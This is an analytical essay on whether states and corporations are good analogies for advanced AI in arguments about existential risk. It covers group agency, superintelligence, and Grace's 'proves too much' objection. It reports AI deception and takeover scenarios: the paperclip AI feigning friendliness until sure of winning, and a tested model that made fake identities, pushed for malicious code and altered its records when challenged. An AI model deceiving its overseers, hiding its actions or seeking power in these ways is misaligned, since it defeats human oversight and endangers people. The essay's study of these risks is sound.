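# Comparing powerful AI systems to states and corporations in arguments about AI risk

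## What is being compared, and what an analogy can show

People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI often compare it to a state or a large company. A state pools the work of thousands of officials, so it can plan and calculate in ways that no individual can match, and it usually outlives everyone who serves in it. States gather money, land and weapons. Their goals do not always match those of their people, and people who object have often been able to do little about it. Much the same is true of large companies. Humans have therefore long lived alongside powerful institutions that they made and only partly control, and writers on AI have drawn very different conclusions from that history.

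*Advanced AI* means an AI system, or many copies working together, able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* means a system far better than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. An organisation is a *collective agent* if one can describe it as having aims and acting on them as a unit, as when newspapers report that France wants a treaty. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it affects or serves want, and the term applies to organisations such as ministries as well as to machines.

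Control and accountability are easy to confuse. *Control* is the ability to set goals and reliably get them met, including through someone or something else. An actor is *accountable* if others can see what it does, require it to justify its actions, and impose consequences. A minister does not control a department that ignores every instruction. If nobody outside the department can inspect, question or punish it, the department is unaccountable, even if it obeys the minister fully.

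### The basic case for AI risk

The usual argument for worrying about AI is that a capable system with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem full time, put the argument in four statements to the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who published them with his replies. The first, which Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve any goal, so a capable AI will not be kind merely because it is clever. The second, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive and to gain resources and power. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which has nothing against people but could use the atoms in their bodies. It will also make more paperclips if it improves itself, acquires resources, and persuades its programmers that it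 is friendly until it is almost sure of winning. The third statement is that AI might gain ability very quickly, or end up with a very large lead, or both. The fourth concludes from the other three that an AI with the wrong goals is a critical problem, because nothing makes its goals right by default and it has ways to gain great power.

One of Caplan's readers argued that we should expect AI systems to have wrong goals simply because every large program so far has contained bugs. Programmers repair the damage by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which they couldn't do for damage to the world.

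Neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence is specific to computers. A government that wants to spread a religion and a government that wants to build railways both need tax revenue, and a coup would stop either one. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about AI has reason to look at the organisations it already seems to describe.

### From Hobbes's artificial man to the forums

The comparison is older than computers. At the start of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes reasoned that if an engine that moves by springs and wheels has a kind of artificial life, then people can make an artificial man as well. He thought they had already done so by making the state, which is bigger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him. In his account, sovereignty is the state's soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, equity and laws are "an artificiall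 Reason and Will", and civil war is its death. Hobbes added that people are both the makers of the state and the material it is made of. People also make AI systems, but from different material, and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, described a literal governing machine in a book review published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. The book was *Cybernetics*, published about two months earlier, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the review among the first articles in the general press about the new computers, when hardly any existed and France almost certainly had none.

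Dubarle started from machines that already worked or seemed close: a device that aims anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a pilot will fly, a machine to run the postal cheque service, and a chess player. He asked why there should not be a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would gather data on production and markets and use average human psychology to work out what would most likely happen next. He borrowed from John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of strategy. If politics is a game with many players, a state with such a machine becomes the best player on every front and the only one that coordinates all the separate decisions. Without violence, just by playing well, it could then offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

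Dubarle did not expect this soon. He argued that the rules of human games are incomplete and change as the players react, and he pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just misjudged the American presidential election. He could see only two ways to make people predictable enough. Either skilled players exploit the ignorance of the mass of players, or people have enough good will to leave the decisions to a few privileged leaders. He wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was a pleasant joke compared with the one that might follow. Dubarle's Leviathan was a state with a machine inside it, and the French original, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), has "Léviathan politique" where the English version that Wiener later published has only "Leviathan".

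Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He feared that one person or group would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, or that politicians would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. This worry about the people who hold the machines does not depend on how good the machines are. He did not fear that machines would take control by themselves, because they were "far too crude and imperfect" to show a thousandth part of a human being's independent purpose. But he knew that this reason applied to the machines of his day, and he described their inability to cope with the range of human situations as the weakness that "saves us so far".

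A few pages later, Wiener reversed the comparison, arguing that an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is itself a machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood. His examples were bureaus, armies, corporations and vast laboratories. He thought they were as deadly as anything made of iron and steel when people hand decisions over to them without first working out what they want.

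The modern version of the comparison took shape largely on internet forums. In 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, a site that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, argued that human morality suits small, mortal creatures who live among their equals. A powerful AI would be neither a tyrant nor a good citizen, the commenter said, because both are roles among equals, and perhaps the decent thing would be for it to delete itself. Another commenter thought this went too far, since an AI worried about its own power could reduce itself to human scale. But this commenter found the comparison with government reasonable, because a mature AI's power would be more like a state's than a person's. Such an AI would probably create many other agents to carry out its purpose, and its initial purpose would determine how they all behaved. A state differs in this respect, because its officials have purposes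 of their own.

Later posters framed the comparison as a question. One, who said they had no technical knowledge, noticed that the standard description of dangerous AI (smarter than any individual, able to enhance itself, not necessarily on humanity's side) fits governments and corporations very well. The poster asked what has kept these institutions from "paperclipping the world", and whether the same thing would work on AI.

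### How to test an analogy

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. So the fact that a state consists of officials and an AI of numbers is not, by itself, an objection to comparing them. When we argue from analogy, we go further and infer that because a familiar case resembles a new one in some ways, the new case also has some other feature of the familiar case.

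According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found a rule that separates good arguments by analogy from bad ones. Counting resemblances doesn't work. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", applied to lines, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

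The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a more useful procedure in 1966: write the two cases in columns, side by side. John Maynard Keynes had earlier supplied names for what goes in the columns. Known likenesses form the *positive analogy* and known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* holds whatever is true of the familiar case and still unknown in the new one, and an argument from analogy tries to move one of these neutral items across. Applied to states and AI, the columns might begin like this:

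| | State or large company | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | People made it, it can out-plan an individual, and its aims can differ from theirs | The same |
| Negative analogy | It acts only through people, who share human needs and can refuse | It can do intellectual work without them |
| Negative analogy | It has no code that would reveal its aims | Researchers can in principle examine its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour |
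| Neutral analogy | Humanity has survived it | Unknown |
| Neutral analogy | Laws, elections and rivals have sometimes restrained it | Unknown |

Hesse's main point was that one must also examine how the features within each column are related. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities are real, but they support his conclusion only if they are the reason Earth has life, and liquid water, which he left out, is probably a large part of that reason. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred in the other. She also required that no essential part of that causal link be among the known differences between the two cases.

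The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both conditions as sound in spirit but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. The philosopher Paul Bartha has loosened the conditions to require a clear connection of some kind in the familiar case and no critical difference in the new one. For arguments about the effects of power, the causal version is the safer guide because nobody has anything like Franklin's experiment to test them. Under that version, a shared feature supports a conclusion only if it produces the result in the known case.

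A closer similarity can make an argument from analogy weaker. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, showing that AI will be as powerful as a state does not make it more likely that people will cope with AI as they coped with states, because power is not what made states bearable.

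It also matters how much the argument is meant to prove. Darwin wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only to a very slight degree, which was enough to justify checking it against the facts. The resemblance between AI and states can easily give that much support to the idea that AI might be hard to control. Estimating the probability of disaster, or ruling it out, requires much stronger evidence.

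### Four uses of one likeness

Writers use the comparison with states and companies for at least four purposes, and each puts weight on a different part of the table.

One reassuring argument is that humanity has survived thousands of years of living with states, some of them monstrous, so it can probably live with AI. This follows only if whatever made states survivable also applies to AI. A reply in the LessWrong discussion suggested two possible explanations for why states were survivable. The first is that governments improve themselves slowly and unreliably. The second is that rulers have a selfish reason to treat people decently, because content and educated people produce more, which lets rulers extract more from them. The writer expected human-level AI to remove that selfish reason.

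People who use the comparison to argue for alarm point to the wars and famines in the same history. On their view, an AI with the capacities of a state and purposes of its own would be a new great power, and the arrival of great powers has often gone badly for those in their way. The inference from states to AI is good if states kill because they are strong and indifferent, but weaker to the extent that they kill because the people who run them are afraid, proud or full of hatred.

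Other writers use the comparison to argue that states and companies are the real danger. Wiener's warning about the people who would use the machine comes close to this view, and David Runciman has written a book on it. Pointing out that AI differs from a state does little to weaken the argument, because it is mainly about what deserves attention first. Its defenders do have to show that worry about AI draws attention away from governments and firms.

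The comparison can also suggest ways to control AI. Societies developed courts, elections and the separation of powers after long trouble with kings and ministers, and a paper by Elsner draws on such checks for this purpose. Whether a check would work on AI depends on why it works on people. An election restrains a minister because the minister wants to stay in office, and because soldiers and clerks will stop obeying a minister who loses. It might do nothing to restrain an AI system that has no wish to stay in power and doesn't need people to obey it.

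Comparing AIs to governments does little by itself to settle whether AI should alarm us. Caplan agrees with Yudkowsky about instrumental convergence and that AIs are not automatically nice. But he thinks "not automatically nice" is a weak reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. In his view, Yudkowsky would need to show a non-trivial chance that AIs will be dangerously un-nice. Caplan accepts that there is such a chance, but only because he expects many governments to build such AIs on purpose, and he does not find this "any more scary than the current existence of un-nice governments". He adds that a greater role for AI makes him a little less worried, given the part that human error and passion have played in nuclear politics.

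A later forum post, *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, makes much the same comparison, arguing that states and companies can reason beyond the smartest individuals, could conceivably live forever, and often have motives that differ from the rest of humanity's. But it also says that they "have already literally enslaved and murdered millions of people", and likens them to the worst fears about AI.

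Both readings of history are accurate, since states have killed millions and humanity has survived all of their crimes. Deciding which of these facts to carry over to AI requires an explanation of why the harm stopped where it did, which further resemblances will not provide. One of Caplan's readers offered part of an explanation, which is that dependence on each other and competition between groups push people to be nice within their own group. This pressure would not apply to an AI that did not depend on people. Another reader thought that Caplan had accepted instrumental convergence too quickly, since it seems to imply that people could make a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Caplan's post does not answer this objection, which is a serious gap because the only route to dangerous AI he found plausible was that governments would build it deliberately.

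Caplan's lack of worry also depends on a forecast. He saw no reason to believe in rapid gains or a very large lead, and wrote in 2016 that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. AI has moved much faster than that remark suggests. The forecast matters because an un-nice AI resembles an un-nice government only while the two are roughly matched in ability, and they may not stay so. Every state that humanity has survived was run by people thinking at human speed. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, another forum piece, illustrates the possible gap with two claims: that no number of people will ever program an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

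## Whether states and companies are superhuman agents

A state or company is a superhuman agent if it pursues goals and is more capable than a person. Something can meet one of these conditions without the other. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no goals, and a dog has goals but isn't superhuman. Arguments about AI risk depend on both conditions, because instrumental convergence applies only to things that pursue goals and is alarming only if they do so well.

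### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out conditions for agency that apply equally to people, organisations and machines. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives three: an agent has states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs; it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals; and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. An airline meets all three if its forecasts show fuel prices rising, its budget sets a profit target, and it therefore buys fuel in advance, even if no employee has read both the forecasts and the budget.

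List argues that needing a property to explain something's behaviour is a provisional reason to believe in that property. We believe in gravity on similar grounds. So if we can't explain what an organisation does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really is one. Economists explain firms as profit-maximisers, and scholars of the Cold War often model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The argument doesn't cover every group. We don't need to treat the pedestrians on a street as a single agent to explain what they do, and List thinks that workers on strike remain separate agents who are cooperating.

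In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical test. They count a group as an agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. Because any behaviour is rational for something that doesn't care what happens, they also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must change in response to at least some changes around it.

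Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common kind of learning program with two parts. An "actor" picks the actions that a "critic" will score most highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward as accurately as it can. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. A company can work the same way if its salespeople want commission, its auditors want accurate books, and the combination pursues profit. Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a single agent, so they treat agency as a matter of degree. They warn that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has separately.

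### Three judges and a contract

The *discursive dilemma* shows that a group's view is not always just its members' views added together. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
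|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each judge's view is consistent. In the version that Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) present, the judges also vote on the legal rule itself, so the court holds four opinions that cannot all be true. The court can resolve this in two obvious ways. If it votes on the premises and accepts what follows, it holds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. If it votes only on the verdict, it finds the defendant not liable but has no set of reasons for this that a majority accepts.

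The same problem arises outside courts and under voting rules other than simple majority. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, treat every proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) argues that any group that declares purposes will face the dilemma, and will have to resolve it by reasoning as a group instead of leaving consistency to its members. For example, a company that has promised one thing to its lenders and another to its customers can't settle each new question just by polling its directors, because the answers may not be consistent.

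With one more premise, a group can approve something that every member opposes. Suppose a three-member board will launch a rocket only if the engine, the weather and the crew are all suitable. One member doubts the engine, another doubts the weather, and the third doubts the crew, so each privately thinks the launch should not go ahead. But if the board votes on each premise separately, each passes by two to one, and the board approves the launch, though nobody has lied or been careless. An organisation can therefore do something that none of the people in charge wanted, even without the conflicts of interest that people usually blame for this.

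### Social and electronic hardware

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) applies the same three conditions to organisations and AI systems. A system has free will, in List's modest sense, if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. List decides whether a system meets each condition by asking which explanation of its behaviour works best. A thermostat fails because we can explain what it does well without mentioning anything it wants. When explaining a system by its aims clearly works better, we are already assuming that it had options.

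On this view, it doesn't matter that a computer follows fixed rules, because a description of its beliefs and goals leaves out most of the physical detail and so is compatible with more than one next step. The system controls an action if it would not have acted without its aim and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. List thinks that companies can pass these tests too, and calls groups and AI systems "two different examples of a similar phenomenon". In the 2021 paper he had gone further and suggested that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic. But he also noted that a group agent can't act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once started, may run with little or no human input.

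The case for treating AI systems as agents has become easier to make in 2026. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cyber-security test of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 model by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model's goal explains all of these steps, while a list of its calculations would not show what they have in common.

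Either kind of agent can also cause harm for which nobody is held fully responsible. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the scale of the disaster. Fourie sees a similar gap in responsibility in security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions that nobody has attributed to a particular person or company.

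### Whether group aims are only a way of speaking

An older view is that talk of what France or Microsoft wants is just convenient shorthand. Fourie traces it to the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who wrote in 1948, during the debate over whether the German people were collectively responsible for the atrocities of the war. Lewis held that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez later argued that a corporation's actions always begin with its members. He said that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, but groups have only "as-if" intentions, which we ascribe by analogy or because doing so is legally useful.

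The rocket board example is a good reply to Lewis, since the board's decision can't be shorthand for what its members think if none of them thinks it. Velasquez's point about consciousness may matter a great deal for blame, but it matters much less for danger. An army with only an as-if intention to take a city is just as dangerous to the people inside. Likewise, the basic case for AI risk doesn't require a machine to be conscious.

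Strategic voting is a bigger problem for List because it weakens the predictions his argument depends on. In the contract case, suppose the court votes on the premises and the second judge cares mainly about the verdict. This judge can pretend to believe that the contract didn't forbid the action. The court then rejects the first premise and acquits. Anyone who treated the court as a single mind would conclude that it had changed its opinion of the contract, when in fact one judge had misrepresented a belief to get the verdict they wanted.

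Real courts also provide some evidence against group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* argues that if a court has a mind of its own, premises that only a minority of its judges supported should set precedent as strongly as rationales that a majority supported. The study did not find that the attitudes of the group diverged from those of its members in this way. Courts are a hard case for group agency, though, because judges vote separately and often publish their disagreements. A company with a chief executive and a chain of command may act much more like a unit. It seems fair to call companies and states agents, but the description fits some better than others and fails when their members work toward sharply conflicting goals.

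### Three ways to be superhuman

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes there. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks they can divide among themselves. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually produce the others.

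According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, companies come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems that would vastly outperform any existing group, so no present company can qualify. He also allows that humanity today might approach superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Whether a company is "superintelligent" therefore depends partly on the standard used, and it is more useful to ask which abilities it has.

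### Companies, one ability at a time

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes this approach. It starts by distinguishing tasks that many people can do in parallel from tasks that they can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on the wings, the engines and the electronics. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than enter its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion.

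The closest thing to an experiment is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put as much effort into any other game. The crowd was clearly much stronger than its average member, though not stronger than the best individual.

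Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to explain why adding people does so little to improve a group's best idea. Each person's idea gets a score, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group keeps the best one. In Miles's simulation, the best score averaged about 125 for a hundred people and about 135 for a thousand. Calculating from a standard deviation of 20 gives higher figures, roughly 150 and 165, but the extra nine hundred people still add only about fifteen points. With seven billion people, the best score would average about 228.

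As Miles says, even this model overestimates companies. People who share an education and an employer tend to have similar ideas, so extra people add less than the model assumes. Someone also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert watching took for a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. A committee of Go players would almost certainly have rejected it if a junior employee had suggested it. Similarly, a company's strategy can't be much better than its leaders' judgement of strategy, however many clever people work for them.

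Hiring more people lets a company do more work in a year, but it doesn't let anyone think faster. Miles compares a company to a disk sent by post, which can carry a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target. An employee may try to stop the thief at once, but the company did its own thinking months or years earlier, when it decided on procedures and staffing. Electronic components, by contrast, could run about ten million times faster than neurons. An AI might need many more steps for each thought, so it wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, but it could still think much faster.

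**Strategic skill.** Arbital considers corporate strategy more like playing Go than designing an airliner. Outsiders and employees can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. A company's share price often falls right after it does something stupid, which means that investors spotted a mistake the company missed. Some firms have run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. These markets can improve forecasts, but nobody knows of a similar method for combining many people's strategic judgement into something better than the best individual's.

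**Self-improvement.** A company can't redesign the brains of its staff, and Arbital argues that most companies show little interest even in the improvements open to them. Few use prediction markets, perhaps because the results embarrass confident managers. A forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, disagrees, pointing out that organisations of all kinds hire analysts and buy analytic software to make better decisions. Both can be right, since companies do try to get smarter but work on the outer layers of their thinking, while an AI system might be able to change the algorithms underneath.

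**Unity of purpose.** Arbital accepts that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths toward the outside world. But company executives also want to stay out of prison and have lives outside work, and they would object to a plan that turned them into paperclips. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would take most of the legal risk and get only part of the benefit. Copies of a single AI could in principle share one goal completely. They could also avoid much of what is lost when people explain themselves in words.

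According to the article, a paperclip-making superintelligence would have the advantages above and might also turn a two-month lead over rival projects into an overwhelming one, whereas a company operates among competitors, governments and customers that are about as capable as it is. Arbital concludes that it is a mistake to call corporations superintelligences and then infer that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations.

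That conclusion is sound, but the list compares ordinary companies with an AI that is assumed to want to kill everyone, so the difference in their goals isn't evidence about the AI systems people will actually build. One of the list's examples is also out of date. In it, a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage by solving protein folding and then designing its own organisms. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without giving anyone such an advantage. The differences in speed, copying and self-modification are much better supported, because they follow from what computers are.

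To keep the comparison simple, Miles leaves out companies that use AI, but this is no longer realistic for large companies. A firm that hands its pricing or programming to AI agents can react faster than its staff can think, and List expected the line between social and electronic hardware to blur in this way. The limits described here apply to organisations in which only people do the thinking.

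### The same abilities in states

States have the same main strength and weakness as companies. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and built an atomic bomb in about three years, which no individual could have done in a lifetime. But a state's strategy, like a company's, depends on a few people's ability to recognise the truth when they hear it. Stalin dismissed the many warnings of a German invasion that Soviet spies and diplomats sent in the months before June 1941.

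States are no faster than companies. During the Cold War, American planners expected that a president might have only minutes to respond to a missile attack, so they spent years preparing a set of options and left one person to choose among them at ordinary human speed. States take even longer to improve themselves. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its government reformed the army, the schools and the administration. A state can use schooling to change the people it will later consist of, which companies mostly can't do, but it has to wait for them to grow up.

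States differ from companies most in how they raise money and use force. A company normally has to persuade people to buy from it, work for it or invest in it. A state can tax them, and rich countries collect about a third of national income in tax on average. It can also imprison people and fight wars. Some companies have used force too. The East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century, but by then it was governing much of India and had become a kind of state. Arbital's point that the law restrains executives personally is also weaker for rulers, who may control the police and the courts. Even when no higher authority can restrain a state, other states of comparable power can still threaten it.

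States do not always last longer than companies, and neither reliably outlives its members. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, shorter than many human lives, while Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traces its founding to 578, stayed independent until 2006.

States are often more divided than companies, because they serve more purposes and can't easily dismiss people who disagree. The American government supported tobacco prices until 2004, forty years after its Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The two policies make sense as the work of separate departments with separate constituencies, but not as the plan of a single agent. The description of a state as one agent can fit very well during a war against a foreign enemy, but it does not fit at all during a civil war.

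The table compares the four cases. The entries for advanced AI describe what its design allows, which may be more than any particular system does.

| | Person | Company | State | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on aims as a unit | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, most clearly in war | Yes, when it pursues a task |
| Work that many can share | Limited to one mind | Superhuman | Superhuman | Superhuman, through many copies |
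| Speed of a single train of thought | Human | Human at best | Human at best | Potentially far above human |
| Quality of its best strategy | Human | About that of its best people, if leaders recognise it | The same | Can exceed the best human, as in Go |
| Self-improvement | Learning, within a fixed brain | Hiring, training and reorganisation | The same, plus schooling over decades | Retraining and changes to its own algorithms |
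| Unity of purpose | Partial | Partial | Often weak | Potentially complete among copies |
| Armed force | Very little | Rarely | Yes | Only what it can control or persuade others to use |
| Power to tax | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lifespan | Decades | Often short, occasionally centuries | Decades to centuries | No natural limit, since people or the system itself can copy it |
| Equals that can resist it | Yes | Yes, and states above it | Other states | Depends on how far ahead it is |

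## The argument that AI risk reasoning proves too much

Companies pursue goals, and they outperform any individual at work that many people can share. If this combination makes AI dangerous, it should make companies dangerous too, yet few people expect Walmart or Toyota to end the human race. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, built an argument on this comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's future.

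### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI"

Grace began by writing out the standard case for catastrophe as she had met it in her reading and in many conversations. In outline it runs:

1. Any superhuman AI system that people build will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future worth no more to humans than an empty universe.
3. A number of such systems could take control of the future away from humans, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.
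4. So if people build superhuman AI, the future will very likely be bad.

There are reasons to believe each premise. People will want AI that pursues goals because it saves them the work of planning, and training might produce such systems even when nobody intends it. Harmful goals are easy to choose by mistake. An AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well at first, then do blatant harm once it gained enough influence. Even if someone found a safe goal, no known method would reliably give an AI system that goal. A system much smarter than people should also be able to get power and resources more easily than they can.

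Grace then restated the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Companies that pursue goals make more money, so the economy favours them. Nobody knows how to give a company a goal that matches everything people care about, and many companies already pursue something close to maximum revenue. Companies also have more brainpower than any one person, so they too should be able to gain power more easily. A few parts of the original argument, such as the point about training, do not apply to companies, but she did not think the argument depended on them.

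Her own argument can be put in four steps:

1. The reasons for expecting catastrophe from superhuman AI apply about equally well to large companies.
2. So if those reasons show that AI will very likely ruin the future, they also show that companies will.
3. But companies will probably not ruin the future.
4. So the reasons, as they stand, do not show that AI very likely will. Anyone who wants to keep that conclusion needs another premise, which must be true of AI and false of companies.

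Grace accepts that companies seek power and that their goals clearly differ from those of the people around them. But these goals overlap enough with people's own that many are glad companies exist, and people have kept the resulting problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

Philosophers say that an argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because God is the greatest thing anyone can conceive, and a thing that exists is greater than one that doesn't. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the greatest conceivable island. One can answer such an objection by accepting the unwelcome conclusion or by finding a relevant difference between the two cases. Some of Anselm's defenders, for instance, say that no island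 could be the greatest conceivable, because any island could be improved, such as by adding another palm tree.

This kind of objection shows that an argument is flawed but not what the flaw is. It also leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Gaunilo, for example, believed in God, and Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern.

Her claim that the reasons apply *about equally well* to companies deserves the most scrutiny. She defines superhuman AI as systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A company meets that standard in designing airliners but not in playing Go, so the AI and company versions of the argument are close only if "superhuman" has this modest meaning in both.

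### Jenner and Treutlein's answer

Grace suggests three differences that might explain why companies do not destroy the world: they are made of humans, who can restrain them somewhat; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough, meaning that they do not pursue one goal consistently. Arbital's list of disanalogies contains versions of all three. Grace says anyone who relies on such a difference must include it in the case for AI risk. For example, if companies are harmless because they aren't smart enough, then an AI that is only as smart as a company should be harmless too, and the case has to show that AI will become much smarter than companies.

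*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that AI systems and companies differ in how far they can grow, because companies have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in four thousand. A group that small might still be dangerous if its members worked together perfectly, but employees only partly share their employer's aims, and coordinating them is difficult.

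Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building more capable AI until some of it can disempower humanity, because they think people will eventually want AI to do even harder things. People want difficult things, such as an end to all disease, and competition makes goals harder to reach. An AI that places political advertisements might win an election for one party, but once the other party has a similar system, winning takes a better one.

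The part of this reply about companies is well supported, since it rests on familiar facts about hiring and coordination. The part about AI is mostly a forecast. Jenner and Treutlein assume that AI powerful enough to overpower humanity is technically possible, because others have discussed this at length. This is the right kind of premise, but a reader who doubts it will have to look elsewhere for evidence. The most relevant evidence is that developers have built much more capable systems every year since 2022, as the forecast requires, though this doesn't show how much capability it would take to overpower everyone else.

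That threshold may also move. Grace points out that AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest tools. An AI agent making pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who could use an image generator. If people can use AI to watch and restrain other AI, humanity's power will grow as the systems it worries about become more powerful. Whether it grows fast enough depends partly on whether AI systems would cooperate against people.

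Jenner and Treutlein also partly accept the conclusion about companies that Grace expected people to reject. They think economic competition could produce very bad outcomes in the long run, but far more slowly than AI gains ability. On this view, the standard case is roughly right about companies except for the timing, and people have much longer to respond.

### Governments as the harder test

One reply to Grace argued that governments are a better test than companies because they are more powerful. Governments may also explain part of companies' good record, because no government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and a strong government might weaken any company that threatened to become a rival. The writer imagined contact with a second Earth where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family. If its people asked whether large organisations were safe, telling them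 only about companies would be a mistake.

Governments also weaken the argument from size. The Chinese state can tax and conscript from a population of 1.4 billion, about one in six of the world's people. States also provide counterparts to both the fast and slow routes to disaster in the standard case for AI risk. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity in days. More slowly, governments have several times gathered nearly all the power in a country and used it to ruin the lives of its people, although none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever.

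One can answer Grace by accepting that the reasoning applies to governments too, because it isn't absurd to think they might destroy civilisation. The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous governments have been.

### How many people governments have killed

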